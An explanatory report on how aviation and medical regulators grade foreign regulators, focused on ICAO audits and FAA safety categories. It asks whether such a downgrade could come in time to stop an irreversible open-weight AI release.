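# Graded trust in foreign safety regulators, and whether a downgrade could come before an irreversible AI release

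## What does it mean to trust a foreign regulator, and to trust it less?

A passenger in London boards a Kenyan airline's flight to Nairobi. Kenya's civil aviation authority certified the aircraft as airworthy, licensed the pilots, approved the maintenance arrangements and gave the airline its permit to operate. British officials did none of that work and have no power over the people who did, but they let the aircraft use a British runway because they trust that the Kenyan authority did its job.

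Medicines and implanted medical devices cross borders on similar terms. Few countries have enough inspectors to repeat every foreign approval. But this trust can become outdated, because a regulator may lose its experienced staff, its budget or its independence while its certificates look the same. Several organisations therefore publish ratings or listings of regulators, here called trust grades, that determine how far others accept their approvals. A downgrade is any lowering of such a grade, including suspension and removal from a list. The schemes are decades old in aviation and newer in medicine. They have lately become relevant to artificial intelligence, where governments may one day have to decide whether to accept each other's safety approvals for models that nobody can take back once they are published.

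### Recognition and reliance

The clearest definitions come from medicine. The *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), takes its terms largely from the World Health Organization (WHO). Recognition means accepting another regulator's decision as valid without repeating the work behind it. Reliance means giving that work significant weight as evidence but still making, and being responsible for, one's own decision.

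Australia and Britain practise recognition for some medical devices, meaning each accepts the other's decision with little or no review. Singapore offers a reliance route for manufacturers that already have approval from one of its chosen reference regulators. The manufacturer submits proof of that approval and a summary of the technical file, and must show that the intended use is essentially the same in Singapore. The Singaporean authority then does a shortened review, can ask for more information, and makes the final decision itself.

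A draft of WHO's *Good reliance practices in regulatory decision-making for medical products* (2020) describes several levels of reliance between repeating a foreign agency's whole assessment and accepting its decision unchecked. At the least, a regulator confirms that the product is the one the foreign agency assessed. It may also check whether the foreign conclusions hold locally, since a drug that keeps well in a cool climate may spoil in a hot one. It can go further and review part of the data itself or share the assessment with other agencies. The draft also advises regulators to rely on an original assessment, and never on a decision based wholly on another agency's. Otherwise several countries could repeat one agency's mistake, each believing that another had checked.

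WHO treats recognition as a more formal kind of reliance that usually needs binding law. The difference matters most when trust falls. A regulator that relies on a foreign regulator's work can start asking for extra documents whenever it has doubts, because it has always made its own decisions. A country that has bound itself to recognise foreign approvals needs a legal ground for stopping. International aviation works mainly through binding recognition.

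### The duty to accept foreign certificates

Under Articles 31 and 32 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty governing international civil aviation (FCDO, 1953), an aircraft on an international flight needs a certificate of airworthiness from the state that registered it, and its crew need licences from the same state. Article 33 obliges every other member to recognise those documents if the requirements for issuing them "are equal to or above the minimum standards" set under the treaty. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets those standards.

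Under the treaty, a state that cannot meet an ICAO standard must notify ICAO of the difference. If an aircraft or pilot fell short of a standard, the certificate must note the details, and the aircraft or pilot may fly abroad only with the permission of each country entered. These rules depend on states reporting their own shortfalls honestly.

A dispute over the DC-10 showed how strictly the duty binds. On 25 May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 lost an engine on take-off from Chicago and crashed, killing all 271 people on board. On 6 June the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded all US-registered DC-10s and closed US airspace to foreign ones. European authorities developed their own inspection programme and began clearing their aircraft to fly within two weeks, but the FAA kept those aircraft out of US airspace until 13 July. Several European airlines sued, and the D.C. Circuit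 ruled in their favour in *British Caledonian Airways v. Bond* (1981).

The D.C. Circuit held that under Article 33 of the Chicago Convention, a country may question a foreign certificate of airworthiness only if the issuing state fails to observe ICAO's minimum standards. The court did not consider whether the DC-10 was safe. The FAA had never alleged such a failure by the European authorities, and had treated its doubts about an aircraft as though they were doubts about the regulators. The court accepted that accusing a foreign state of neglect is diplomatically delicate, but said a government that wants to use this ground must make the accusation anyway.

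This is one American court's reading, though the treaty text supports it well. If it is right, a host country worried about foreign aircraft needs to know something about the foreign regulator, and should find out before an emergency. The host can also restrict access, because scheduled airlines need its permission to fly in. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* describes standard clauses in US air transport agreements that let either side suspend an airline's rights when the other side is not maintaining the standards. The two sides normally consult first, unless the danger is immediate. These clauses also depend on the other government's conduct, so the host still needs evidence about it.

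Without such checks, states can only assume that others meet the proviso in Article 33, and for decades they largely did. ICAO audited 181 states between March 1999 and July 2004, in the early years of its audit programme, USOAP. According to a study by the ICAO Secretariat, "considerable numbers" of them had deficiencies in licensing crews, overseeing airline operations or certifying aircraft. So more than half a century after the treaty, many states fell short of some of the requirements on which other states' duty to honour their certificates depended.

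### Product, company and regulator

The DC-10 case shows how easily people confuse judgements that need different evidence. Judging a product requires examining it. In 1979 inspectors found cracks where the engine pylons joined the wings, and investigators linked a pattern of these cracks to a maintenance shortcut in which mechanics used a forklift to move the engine and pylon as one piece. These findings were not evidence of whether the British or Swiss authorities were competent.

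A judgement on a company concerns how it runs its operations. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment Assessor's Checklist* (2025) includes the requirement that an airline hold an air operator certificate from its home state. Some hosts add their own check. The European Union (2014), for example, requires every foreign airline that flies there commercially to hold a European authorisation as well as its home certificate.

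Assessors judge a regulator by its laws, staffing, training and inspections, and by whether anyone follows up on the problems inspectors find. The FAA's country assessments work this way, and the FAA states that they do not evaluate any particular airline's safety compliance.

In a single announcement in June 2026, the European Commission made one decision about an airline and another about a country's aviation oversight. The Commission's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026) reports that it banned Air Express Algeria because European experts had found shortcomings in the airline itself, and lifted its ban on all airlines from Kyrgyzstan in recognition of the country's progress in overseeing aviation. The list then held 154 banned airlines. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026) reports that 126 were there because the Commission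 considered the authorities of 16 countries inadequate, 22 held Russian certificates, and only six were there for their own deficiencies.

Judgements on regulators dominate because one assessment covers every airline that the authority supervises, including airlines that do not exist yet. But the assessment does not distinguish between those airlines, so a careful airline under a weak authority is penalised along with a careless one. A good grade for the authority is also only indirect evidence that a particular aircraft is safe.

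### What a grade looks like and what lowering it does

The simplest trust grade is pass or fail. The FAA, for example, sorts countries into those that meet ICAO standards and those that do not. Such a grade is easy to read and act on, but it hides gradual decline, because a regulator can weaken for years and keep its passing grade until somebody decides that it no longer meets the standard.

Other schemes use ordered levels. WHO (2021) sorts medicines regulators into four levels of maturity, from systems where only some elements of regulation exist to advanced ones that keep improving. In principle, more levels allow assessors to make a small downgrade early, where a two-category scheme would allow only a large one late, but assessors may not do so in practice.

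A grade can also be limited to certain products or tasks. WHO publishes a list of authorities whose performance it has evaluated, and specifies which products or tasks each listing covers. An authority might qualify for vaccines but not other medicines, or for inspecting factories but not overseeing clinical trials. Limited grades suit regulators that, like most large organisations, do some jobs better than others. They also let assessors withdraw trust from one part of an agency's work without changing the grade for the rest.

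Whether a listing signals trust depends on the list. WHO's list names authorities that others may rely on, so removing an authority downgrades it. The European list names airlines to keep out, so adding a country's airlines downgrades its regulator.

A downgrade may serve only as a warning. The European Commission lists some airlines that do not fly to Europe, and according to The Local's *Which airlines are banned in the European Union and why* (2026), the purpose is to alert people who travel elsewhere. A survey that the Commission published with the June update suggests that such warnings could affect bookings, since only 8% of respondents said they would book with a listed airline. But only 12% check the list before they fly, and answers about a hypothetical booking are weak evidence of what people do when offered a cheap ticket. Removal from WHO's list also works mainly as information.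 WHO publishes its reasons and lets each regulator or purchasing agency decide how to respond.

A stronger measure is to stop a country's airlines from expanding their service. When the FAA finds a country's safety oversight inadequate, it puts the country in its lower category. That country's airlines may then keep their American services at existing levels, but they may not start new ones. They also may not begin new codeshares, in which one airline sells seats on another's flights under its own name. This puts pressure on the foreign government and limits the number of passengers exposed to the risk, though passengers on the existing flights remain exposed.

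The strongest measure is exclusion. Airlines under a European ban may not land in the EU or fly over it. Under partial bans, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo may fly to Europe only with specified types of aircraft.

### Releases that nobody can withdraw

All these measures work only if someone can still get hold of the dangerous product. The 1979 grounding of the DC-10 worked because an aircraft is registered, has an owner and needs runways. No DC-10 flew in American airspace for five weeks, and afterwards the aircraft returned to service. A faulty batch of tablets can be traced through wholesalers and pharmacies by the number on the box, so a recall can retrieve much of what patients have not yet taken.

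The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, explains why a developer cannot reverse an open-weight release of an AI model. In such a release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the numerical parameters that are set in training and determine how the model responds, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can delete their own copies, which will stop many casual users, but they cannot delete the copies that people have already saved and can post elsewhere. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. With a closed model, which users reach only through the company's own service, the company can apply a fix for everyone at once.

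Safeguards do not reliably survive release, because users can remove them with further training. Anyone assessing what a release might lead to therefore has to consider what the model could do after someone deliberately alters it, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends. The same document puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the leading closed ones, so the models in question are capable.

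An irreversible release can be harmless or even useful. Open weights let researchers and poorer institutions study and adapt systems they could never afford to build, and if a model is too weak to do serious damage, it matters little that the release can't be undone. Irreversibility becomes a problem when a regulator approves a release it should have stopped.

If an aviation authority's oversight weakens and other countries lower its grade only after an airliner crashes, they have failed the people on that flight but can still protect passengers on later ones. If an AI oversight body weakens in the same way and approves a dangerous open-weight model, lowering its grade afterwards does nothing about that model and can affect only those the body has yet to approve.

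Much depends on the detection lag, the time between the weakening of a regulator's oversight and its downgrade. Aviation and medicine can tolerate a fairly long lag, though people have sometimes died as a result. A scheme for open-weight AI would have to complete the downgrade after the regulator's oversight weakened but before its first bad approval, and nobody knows in advance how long that interval will be. We therefore need to find out whether existing schemes downgrade regulators before the harm or after it.

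## How does ICAO audit national aviation regulators?

For about half a century after the Chicago Convention, ICAO did not systematically check whether states met its standards. At its 1992 Assembly of all member states, concerns arose that some states seemed unable to oversee their own aviation, according to the background page *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*.

ICAO's *Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Manual* (2011) describes a voluntary assessment scheme that began in March 1996, in which only the assessed state received the full report. The assessors soon found many deficiencies, and the heads of national aviation authorities met in Montreal in November 1997 to discuss them. In 1998, ICAO's Assembly voted for mandatory audits, which began in January 1999.

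ICAO cannot send auditors into a country without its consent, even though the audits are called "mandatory". Each state signs an agreement to take part. If a state refuses, ICAO reports this to its governing Council and tells the other member states.

The early audits covered only personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. From 2005 ICAO extended them to nearly all its safety standards and committed to auditing every state at least once every six years. A fixed cycle gives stable and failing regulators the same priority. In 2007 the Assembly asked for alternatives, and a study group compared six. ICAO chose continuous monitoring, hoping to assign auditors according to risk and make better use of its money. The new system formally began in January 2013.

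ICAO's *Overview of USOAP CMA* (2023), a set of training slides, describes a system meant to collect information continuously, with occasional audits. States must keep several records up to date online, including a description of their aviation activity and an assessment of themselves against the audit questions. ICAO adds information from its regional offices and from partners such as the FAA, the EU's aviation safety agency and the airlines' trade association, IATA. It then considers past results, traffic, accident rates and any reorganisation of the authority when deciding which states to visit.

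### The eight critical elements

ICAO divides a state's oversight into eight "critical elements". Its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* sets out these elements and the average scores for 2014 and 2024. Elements 1 to 5 cover what a state has to establish, such as laws and a trained inspectorate, while elements 6 to 8 cover whether the state uses them. The table also gives the number of audit questions for each element in the edition ICAO used from 2022 to 2024.

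| Critical element | In plain words | Questions | Average score, 2014 | Average score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Primary aviation legislation | A law that gives officials the power to oversee aviation and enforce the rules | 30 | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| 2. Specific operating regulations | Detailed national rules that match ICAO's standards | 109 | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| 3. State system and functions | An authority with clear duties, enough staff and enough money | 72 | 60.8% | 72.6% |
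| 4. Qualified technical personnel | Inspectors with suitable qualifications and regular training | 51 | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| 5. Technical guidance, tools and safety-critical information | Manuals, procedures and equipment for inspectors, and guidance for the industry | 130 | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| 6. Licensing, certification, authorization and approval | Checks that people and companies meet the rules before they start work | 233 | 69.4% | 74.0% |
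| 7. Surveillance | Inspections to make sure that they still meet the rules afterwards | 113 | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| 8. Resolution of safety issues | Action, including enforcement, to get known problems fixed in time | 52 | 55.1% | 57.1% |

Auditors examine these elements across eight areas: legislation, the organisation of the authority, personnel licensing and training, aircraft operations, airworthiness, accident investigation, air navigation services (which include air traffic control) and aerodromes. Each audit question belongs to one element and one area.

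The state has to support its answers with evidence. Auditors read laws and files, interview officials and visit facilities. If they don't see enough evidence, they mark the question "not satisfactory". They leave out questions that don't apply. For example, a country with no aircraft manufacturers doesn't have to show that it can certify new designs.

The averages for all eight elements improved over the decade. Elements 1 to 5 gained 9.6 percentage points on average, while elements 6 to 8 gained about 3.7, and the resolution of safety issues gained only 2. Passing a regulation or running a training course is easier than making an airline correct a fault year after year. This matters to anyone relying on a foreign certificate, because safety laws don't protect passengers unless someone applies them.

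### How the score works, and what it can hide

ICAO calls its score Effective Implementation (EI). The formula is:

EI (%) = (satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions) × 100

If 600 questions apply to a state and auditors mark 420 of them satisfactory, its EI is 420 ÷ 600 = 70%. ICAO can calculate the same figure for a single element or area.

Every question has the same weight, so elements with few questions have little effect on the total. Suppose that 40 of the 600 questions concern the resolution of safety issues, which is about their share of ICAO's full list. Failing all 40 would lower the state's overall EI by less than seven percentage points. If the state passes 10 of the 40 and 410 of the other 560, it scores 25% for that element but 70% overall. Its inspectors may be finding faults that nobody makes the airlines repair, and a reader who looks only at the total would not know.

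ICAO publishes more detailed results than the single total. It calculates a separate EI for elements 6 to 8, though well over half of the questions in it concern licensing and certification. Another score covers 212 "priority" questions that ICAO considers most closely tied to operational risk. A low score on these means urgent action is needed and may indicate a more serious kind of problem, which ICAO handles through a separate procedure.

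### Significant Safety Concerns

ICAO raises a Significant Safety Concern (SSC) when a state lets the holder of an approval keep using it despite not meeting the minimum requirements, and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. For example, an authority might let an airline keep flying without meeting the conditions of its operating certificate. An SSC concerns a specific, urgent failure, so a state can in principle have a respectable EI and an SSC at the same time.

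The procedure, as ICAO describes it, runs as follows:

1. Auditors on a visit, or staff monitoring information at headquarters, find evidence of a possible SSC. On a visit, the team leader tells the state immediately so that it can start to fix the problem.
2. A committee at ICAO reviews the evidence and confirms or dismisses the concern within 15 days. If it confirms the concern, it notifies the state by letter.
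3. The state has 15 days to reply with evidence of what it has done.
4. The committee reviews the reply. If the state has solved the problem, ICAO writes to say so and the matter ends there. If not, ICAO publishes the SSC to all member states on a restricted website and in a bulletin.
5. If the SSC is still unresolved after 90 days, ICAO puts it on its public website.
6. The state reports its progress online. The committee reviews the evidence and can recommend a visit to verify that the corrections are real. Once satisfied, it closes the SSC, and ICAO removes the notice from both websites and announces the resolution.

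Other governments can therefore learn of a serious failure about a month after ICAO's staff find it, while passengers may wait three months or more. The hearing gives the state a strong reason to act quickly, because the state can still avoid publication. ICAO's parallel programme for aviation security works similarly. Between 2022 and 2024, states dealt with 17 preliminary security concerns before publication (ICAO, 2025).

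These deadlines are short for an international organisation, but they run from when ICAO finds the evidence. If an authority began neglecting its airlines three years before the auditors came, the detection lag is three years plus about a month for the procedure.

### Questions and checks from a distance

ICAO can send a state a mandatory information request without waiting for a visit. The state must then supply information or documents about its oversight. ICAO may do this when a partner raises concerns, when a state's answers contradict other evidence or when the responsible authority changes significantly. The state normally has a month to reply, and ICAO gives no extensions where the safety concern is serious. If the reply is late or incomplete, ICAO can raise an SSC or mark the relevant questions "not satisfactory", which lowers the state's EI.

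In principle, this is the programme's best tool for catching a decline early, because ICAO can use it without travelling and in response to a tip from another regulator. But ICAO used it only four times from 2022 to 2024, each time with a different state, and closed all four requests satisfactorily. Perhaps few cases justified it. ICAO's partners may also seldom pass on their doubts, or ICAO may be reluctant to use a tool that looks like an accusation.

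Off-site validation is mostly for states that have corrected earlier failings. They upload their evidence, and experts at headquarters decide whether to change the marks. ICAO restricts this mainly to questions about what a state has established. An expert in Montreal can read a new regulation, but needs to speak to inspectors and look at their records to judge whether they enforce it. For most questions on elements 6 to 8, the experts must therefore visit or hold live interviews by video. This is a sensible precaution, but it also makes it easier for states to get credit for better paperwork than for better inspections. That may partly explain why their scores for elements 1 to 5 have risen faster.

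### What the audits have found

By the end of 2024 ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 member states. The exceptions were Dominica, Kiribati, Somalia, South Sudan, Tuvalu and Yemen. The average EI is 67.71% in the paper for the 2025 Assembly and 68.67% in the results report. The figures probably differ because the higher one covers only the 159 states that had been through at least one activity under continuous monitoring. Either way, the average state fails nearly a third of the questions that apply to it.

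Scores vary widely around the average. ICAO counts 86 states with an EI of 75% or higher, but 54 of the 187 audited states were below 60%. The weakest element was the resolution of safety issues, at 57.14%, followed by surveillance at 63.07% and the qualifications of technical staff at 63.21%. Among the audit areas, airworthiness scored highest, at 82.5%, and accident investigation lowest, at 56.05%. ICAO reports that many states still lack the laws, money and people to investigate accidents properly.

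Over the three years, ICAO identified eleven SSCs and states resolved five, including some from before the period. Nine remained open on 31 December 2024, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe. Eight dated from 2022 to 2024. The ninth dated from 2018, so publicity had not been enough to get it fixed in about six years.

ICAO compared the results of 42 audits from 2022 to 2024 with each state's previous score. The score rose in 25 cases, by about 11 points on average, and fell in the other 17, by about 17 points. Over the longer period from 2014 to 2024, 50 scores rose and 39 fell. This longer record shows that large declines are common, though ICAO emphasises it as a sign that audits improve oversight, which may also be right. Stricter auditors or new questions may explain some of the falls, but the change of questions in 2022 probably explains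 little, since it lowered the global average by only about 1.5%.

ICAO's figures do not show when those 17 regulators began to weaken, which could have been any time since the previous audit. That audit might have been many years earlier. ICAO carried out 36 full audits and six narrower ones in the three years, or 14 a year. At that rate it would need more than 13 years to audit all 187 states. It made other visits, but mainly to check whether states had corrected known failings.

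States can also postpone audit activities, and they postponed ten from 2022 to 2024. *USOAP Insight* (2026), the newsletter of ICAO's audit programme, reports seven postponements in 2025, when ICAO completed only 20 activities. It also reports 2,862 new findings and 985 closed ones that year. When a state postpones late, ICAO often cannot prepare another country's audit in time and has to cancel the slot. A regulator in trouble has more reason to ask for a delay. ICAO's current rules allow it to respond to postponements with a mandatory information request and, if appropriate, a Significant Safety Concern (SSC).

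Meanwhile, the old EI score does not expire. It changes when ICAO completes an audit or validation, or revises its questions. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took over the monitoring office in 2026, told the newsletter that ICAO needs to explore time limits for old audit results, though it has made no formal decision. A study group of experts from national and regional authorities is due to meet between September 2026 and May 2027 to consider wider changes, including a greater focus on outcomes in audits. ICAO has already revised its questions, and most of the new edition applied from July 2025, according to its *Update on USOAP CMA SSP Protocol Questions*. Questions on how states oversee airlines' and other companies' own safety management followed in August 2026, after ICAO had trained its auditors to distinguish procedures that exist only on paper from those that people use.

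### Why an audit bars nobody

ICAO has no power to ground an airline or close a route. It audits governments, not their airlines. Its manual says that it fully respects each state's authority over safety oversight, including decisions about how to correct deficiencies. ICAO's public website *USOAP Results* lists the scores with a caution that an SSC does not necessarily mean that any particular airline, airport or aircraft is unsafe. ICAO gives the detailed findings to other member states, which can take whatever action they think necessary. It refers worried travellers to national and regional authorities for advice.

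An SSC can still help a government that wants to act. An SSC about airworthiness is close to a formal finding that the issuing state fails to observe ICAO's minimum standards, which is the ground the court required in the DC-10 case. It comes from a body both countries belong to, so the host does not have to make the accusation alone. A low EI is weaker evidence. It suggests an authority does parts of its job badly, but it does not show that any given certificate falls below the standard, and whether it predicts accidents is a separate question.

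Governments that read the findings decide how to respond. They can ask for more evidence, inspect the country's aircraft more often when they land, restrict its airlines or do nothing. When ICAO raised SSCs about India and Thailand, the consequences for their airlines abroad depended on other governments' decisions.

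## How does the US FAA downgrade a country?

The United States grades foreign regulators through a programme that grew out of a crash. On 25 January 1990 Avianca Flight 52, a Boeing 707 from Colombia, circled for more than an hour in bad weather waiting to land in New York. It ran out of fuel and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people on board. The crew had never declared an emergency. The crash drew attention to how little the FAA knew about the authorities whose certificates it accepted. It did not prove that Colombia's aviation authority was negligent, since competent regulators also supervise airlines that crash.

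In the early 1990s, more than 300 foreign airlines from over 90 countries had licences to fly to the US. In *FAA's Efforts to Improve Oversight of Foreign Carriers*, Allen Li (1994) of Congress's audit agency told Congress that FAA inspectors mostly checked these airlines' aircraft markings, pilot licences and airworthiness certificates. These inspections could not show whether the authority that issued a certificate did its job.

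The FAA announced a new programme in June 1991. According to the FAA's 2016 order *International Aviation Safety Assessment Program*, officials first visited 12 countries whose airlines wanted to fly to the US. Their findings led the FAA to formally establish the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) programme in August 1992. The FAA began publishing the ratings in September 1994.

By then the FAA had assessed 30 countries. Two-thirds of the authorities were deficient in some way at first, according to the FAA's policy statement *Public Disclosure of the Results of Foreign Civil Aviation Authority Assessments* (1994). When the ratings came out, 17 countries met the standards, nine did not and four had a conditional rating. So perhaps seven authorities had corrected their failings during private talks, before any grade was public. Some failures were basic. Li reported that the FAA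 had found some authorities with no inspectors and others with no aviation regulations.

Publishing the ratings drew protests. The journalist Jane Levere reported in the mid-1990s that the ratings were badly damaging some foreign airlines' finances and that many people in the industry thought the process was unfair.

### From three categories to two

The first published scale had three steps:

| Category | What the FAA had found | Effect on the country's airlines |
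|---|---|---|
| I, acceptable | The authority licenses and oversees airlines to ICAO standards | They may fly to the US and apply for new services |
| II, conditional | The authority falls short in some areas, and the FAA is "negotiating actively" to get them corrected | Existing flights continue, with closer inspection |
| III, unacceptable | The authority lacks essentials such as adequate laws, technical expertise or trained inspectors | They may not fly to the US with their own aircraft and crews |

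Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Clarification Concerning Examination of Foreign Air Carriers' Request for Expanded Economic Authority* (1995), airlines from a country in the middle category could keep and renew their existing services, but the department would not approve new or larger ones until the country reached Category I.

The FAA's later policy statement, *Changes to the International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* (2000), explains that the agency had normally put a failing country in Category II if one of its airlines was already flying to the US at the time of the assessment, and in Category III if none was. Two equally weak authorities could therefore get different grades because only one country had an airline flying to the US. From the definitions, people naturally assumed that Category II countries were closer to meeting the standards. The FAA called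 this a "misimpression" and in May 2000 merged the two into a single Category 2. It kept an asterisk for countries that had no flights to the US when it assessed them.

After the change, the public could no longer tell from the rating whether a failing authority was working with the FAA on corrections. The scale also lost a threat. Previously, a government in Category II that stopped cooperating could, on paper, fall to Category III and have its airlines' flights stopped, but Category 2 is now the lowest grade. The FAA can still advise the Department of Transportation to review the airlines' permissions if the country is not making lasting progress, but this is discretionary and does not show up in the rating.

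The old middle category would not have given much early warning, though, because it was for authorities that had already failed. To warn of a decline, a scale needs a step for regulators that still pass but are getting worse. IASA has never had one in force, although the FAA proposed in 2024 to mark Category 1 countries that it was about to reassess. The checks are thorough (the checklist on operating regulations alone runs to 19 pages), and OPSGROUP, an information service for people who run international flights, finds it odd that they produce only two possible results.

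### What starts an assessment

A foreign airline that wants to fly its own aircraft to the US needs an economic licence from the Department of Transportation and operating permission from the FAA, which is part of the department. When an airline from an unrated country applies to fly to the US or to carry a US airline's code, the department asks the FAA to assess that country's aviation authority. Reuters' *Kazakhstan expects FAA blessing for direct US flights ahead of Trump-hosted G20* (2026) reports that Kazakhstan, which wants its first direct flights to the US, expects to hear in December 2026 whether it will get Category 1.

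First assessments therefore happen because an airline wants access to the US market. The country has a strong reason to prepare, and no passengers are at risk on its airlines' US flights while it waits. It is harder to catch a decline in an authority that already has Category 1, because the FAA has to decide on its own to reassess it.

The FAA can downgrade a country whenever it has reason to believe that the country no longer meets the standards. The 2000 policy also called for a review of every rating at least once every two years, but a review did not have to include a visit. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2010), the FAA each year scored the 53 countries whose airlines then flew to the US and picked ten to visit the following year. The scores took into account groundings, accident reports, problems that inspectors had found on parked aircraft, and the financial health of the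 airlines and their countries.

This is a sensible use of a small team, but most of these indicators concern airlines. If an authority loses its best inspectors, its airlines may keep flying well for years out of habit, and the score would hardly change. At ten visits a year, a country with a low score could also wait a long time for one. Malaysia received Category 1 in 2003 and lost it after a visit in 2019.

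Congress made regular assessments a legal requirement in the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 but set no interval between them. The act's provisions on IASA are now in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*.

### The checklist and the visit

FAA assessors use ICAO's eight critical elements but apply them only to personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness, leaving out airports, air traffic control and security. They judge the authority by ICAO's standards, not by American rules. IASA therefore gives the FAA the kind of evidence that the court demanded in the DC-10 case.

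The authority normally fills in the checklist before the visit, which takes about a week, according to the FAA's policy statement *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program Change* (2013). The team has a leader and at least one expert each in operations, maintenance and aviation law. They go through the checklist with local officials, read a sample of the records and ask further questions where something looks wrong. They usually visit an airline or two, but only to see how the authority deals with them.

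The FAA can also use reliable information from other sources, even in place of its own assessment. So in principle it could downgrade a country based on an ICAO audit, without sending anyone there.

An authority gets Category 1 only if it meets the standards in all eight elements, and otherwise it gets Category 2. This rule is much stricter than ICAO's Effective Implementation score, in which strong elements can offset weak ones. But Category 2 does not distinguish an authority with one weak element from one with no inspectors.

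### From findings to formal notice

The team briefs the authority on its findings before the assessment ends, and the FAA then sends it a written record. If the findings include failures to meet ICAO standards, the FAA requests "final discussions". At this meeting, the two sides review each finding, the authority presents evidence of what it has corrected since the visit, and they record which findings remain open.

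The U.S. Code requires the FAA to notify the country of its failings and to request and begin final discussions within 90 days of that notice. In an August 2024 proposal, the FAA said it would hold the final discussion no earlier than 15 calendar days after delivering its written findings. This minimum, which Congress did not include in the Act, protects the country from being rushed.

The 90-day limit also covers only one part of the process. The law sets no deadline for the FAA to send its notice after a visit or to decide after the discussions end, and no limit on how long the discussions may last.

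If failings remain after the discussions, the FAA consults the Secretary of Transportation and the Secretary of State, and then notifies the foreign government. The FAA must also recommend corrective action, publish the country's name on its website and in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), and brief two committees of Congress. A downgrade is a diplomatic matter as well as a technical finding, and the State Department knows about it before the public does.

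Assessors visited Malaysia in April 2019, the FAA and Malaysia discussed the results in July, and the FAA announced the downgrade to Category 2 on 11 November (FAA, 2019). Malaysia officially stayed in Category 1 during those seven months or so. Mexico likewise kept Category 1 in October 2026 while it had 21 findings to correct, with a final ruling due in February 2027, according to El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026).

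ICAO takes only about a month to tell other governments of a Significant Safety Concern. The FAA's procedure is slower to give a country time to correct its failings and avoid the lower grade. Passengers benefit more when a country fixes its aviation authority than when the FAA accurately rates a failing one, but the slower procedure adds months to the detection lag.

Under the Act, the FAA may act immediately if it finds a condition that threatens the safety of people travelling to or from the country. It must then immediately tell the Secretary of State, who can issue a travel advisory.

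### A freeze on services

When a country is rated Category 2, its airlines may continue their existing services to the US but may not change them or add new ones using their own aircraft and crews. The FAA usually inspects the existing flights more closely. The rating does not cover the airlines' domestic flights or their flights to third countries.

A downgrade also affects codeshares. The concern is that an American might buy a ticket from a US airline and then fly on a poorly supervised foreign one. The FAA describes codeshares as limited to existing levels after a downgrade, but it has gone further in practice. After it downgraded Mexico in 2021, US airlines had to remove their codes from flights operated by Mexican airlines.

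As an exception, an airline from a Category 2 country may start a new service with a wet-leased aircraft, meaning one that it hires together with a crew. The aircraft must come from a US airline, or from an airline of a Category 1 country that already has permission to fly its own aircraft to the US. The grade measures the airline's home regulator, whose weakness matters less here because a competent authority supervises the leased aircraft and its crew.

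The FAA lets existing flights continue because it has judged the country's aviation authority and knows much less about each airline. Airlines that already fly to the US also have a record with American inspectors, unlike newcomers. A ban would severely penalise a good airline for its government's failings, and might lead that government to retaliate against US airlines.

The argument holds only if the closer inspections make up for weak supervision, and in the early years they probably did not. Li told Congress in 1994 that the FAA had started inspecting troubled airlines more often but had not made the inspections more thorough. Inspectors could still miss faulty engine controls or a shortage of oxygen. Even a thorough inspection of a parked aircraft cannot show whether its pilots get proper training.

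If none of a country's airlines flew to the US at the time of the assessment, the FAA's freeze on their services is effectively a ban. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* puts such countries in a separate group within Category 2, whose airlines may not begin flights except with wet-leased aircraft. A large airline with an established US network loses much less at first, though it may lose a good deal over time if its competitors expand.

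The FAA's usual policy is to impose only the freeze, but the law would also let it stop existing flights. Once final discussions have failed, the U.S. Code lets the agency withhold, revoke or attach conditions to the operating authority of the country's airlines.

### Getting back to Category 1, and leaving the list

A country in Category 2 can ask for a reassessment when it thinks it is ready. A policy statement in the Federal Register (2022), which the FAA has since suspended, restated this as existing practice. It said that one way to show readiness is a plan showing how the country's aviation authority has dealt with each finding. The FAA can help correct the failings under an agreement between the two governments. But the authority has to correct all of them for the country to return to Category 1, and there is no intermediate grade for correcting only some.

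The last stage can be fairly quick. Thailand's final reassessment began in November 2024 and produced 36 findings, and the country regained Category 1 on 22 April 2025, according to its aviation authority, CAAT. But countries have no deadline for regaining the rating, and one whose airlines don't plan to expand in the US may have little reason to try.

A country can also leave the list without being upgraded or downgraded. Before 2013 the FAA kept ratings on the list even when it had hardly dealt with the authority for years. Under the 2013 policy it removes a country after four years if three conditions hold:

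- none of the country's airlines flies to the US
- none of them takes part in a codeshare with a US airline
- the authority has no significant dealings with the FAA

The FAA notifies a country's aviation authority before removing the country from the list for inactivity. After removal, the country's airlines can't fly their own aircraft to the US or carry a US airline's code until the authority passes a full new assessment. For a former Category 1 country, removal has much the same effect on future flights as a downgrade, even though the FAA has found nothing wrong. The FAA reasons that old information about a regulator becomes unreliable, whereas ICAO sets no expiry date on its scores. The 2024 Act requires the FAA to remove inactive countries but lets it set the period of inactivity, which it has proposed cutting to two years.

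### The current list

The FAA list dated 18 April 2025 has 84 entries, of which 80 are in Category 1. The four in Category 2 are:

- Bangladesh
- Russia
- Venezuela
- the Eastern Caribbean Civil Aviation Authority, which serves Antigua and Barbuda, Dominica, Grenada, St Kitts and Nevis, St Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines

This was still the latest published list in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *FAA's Latest Published Results List Places India in Category 1* (2026).

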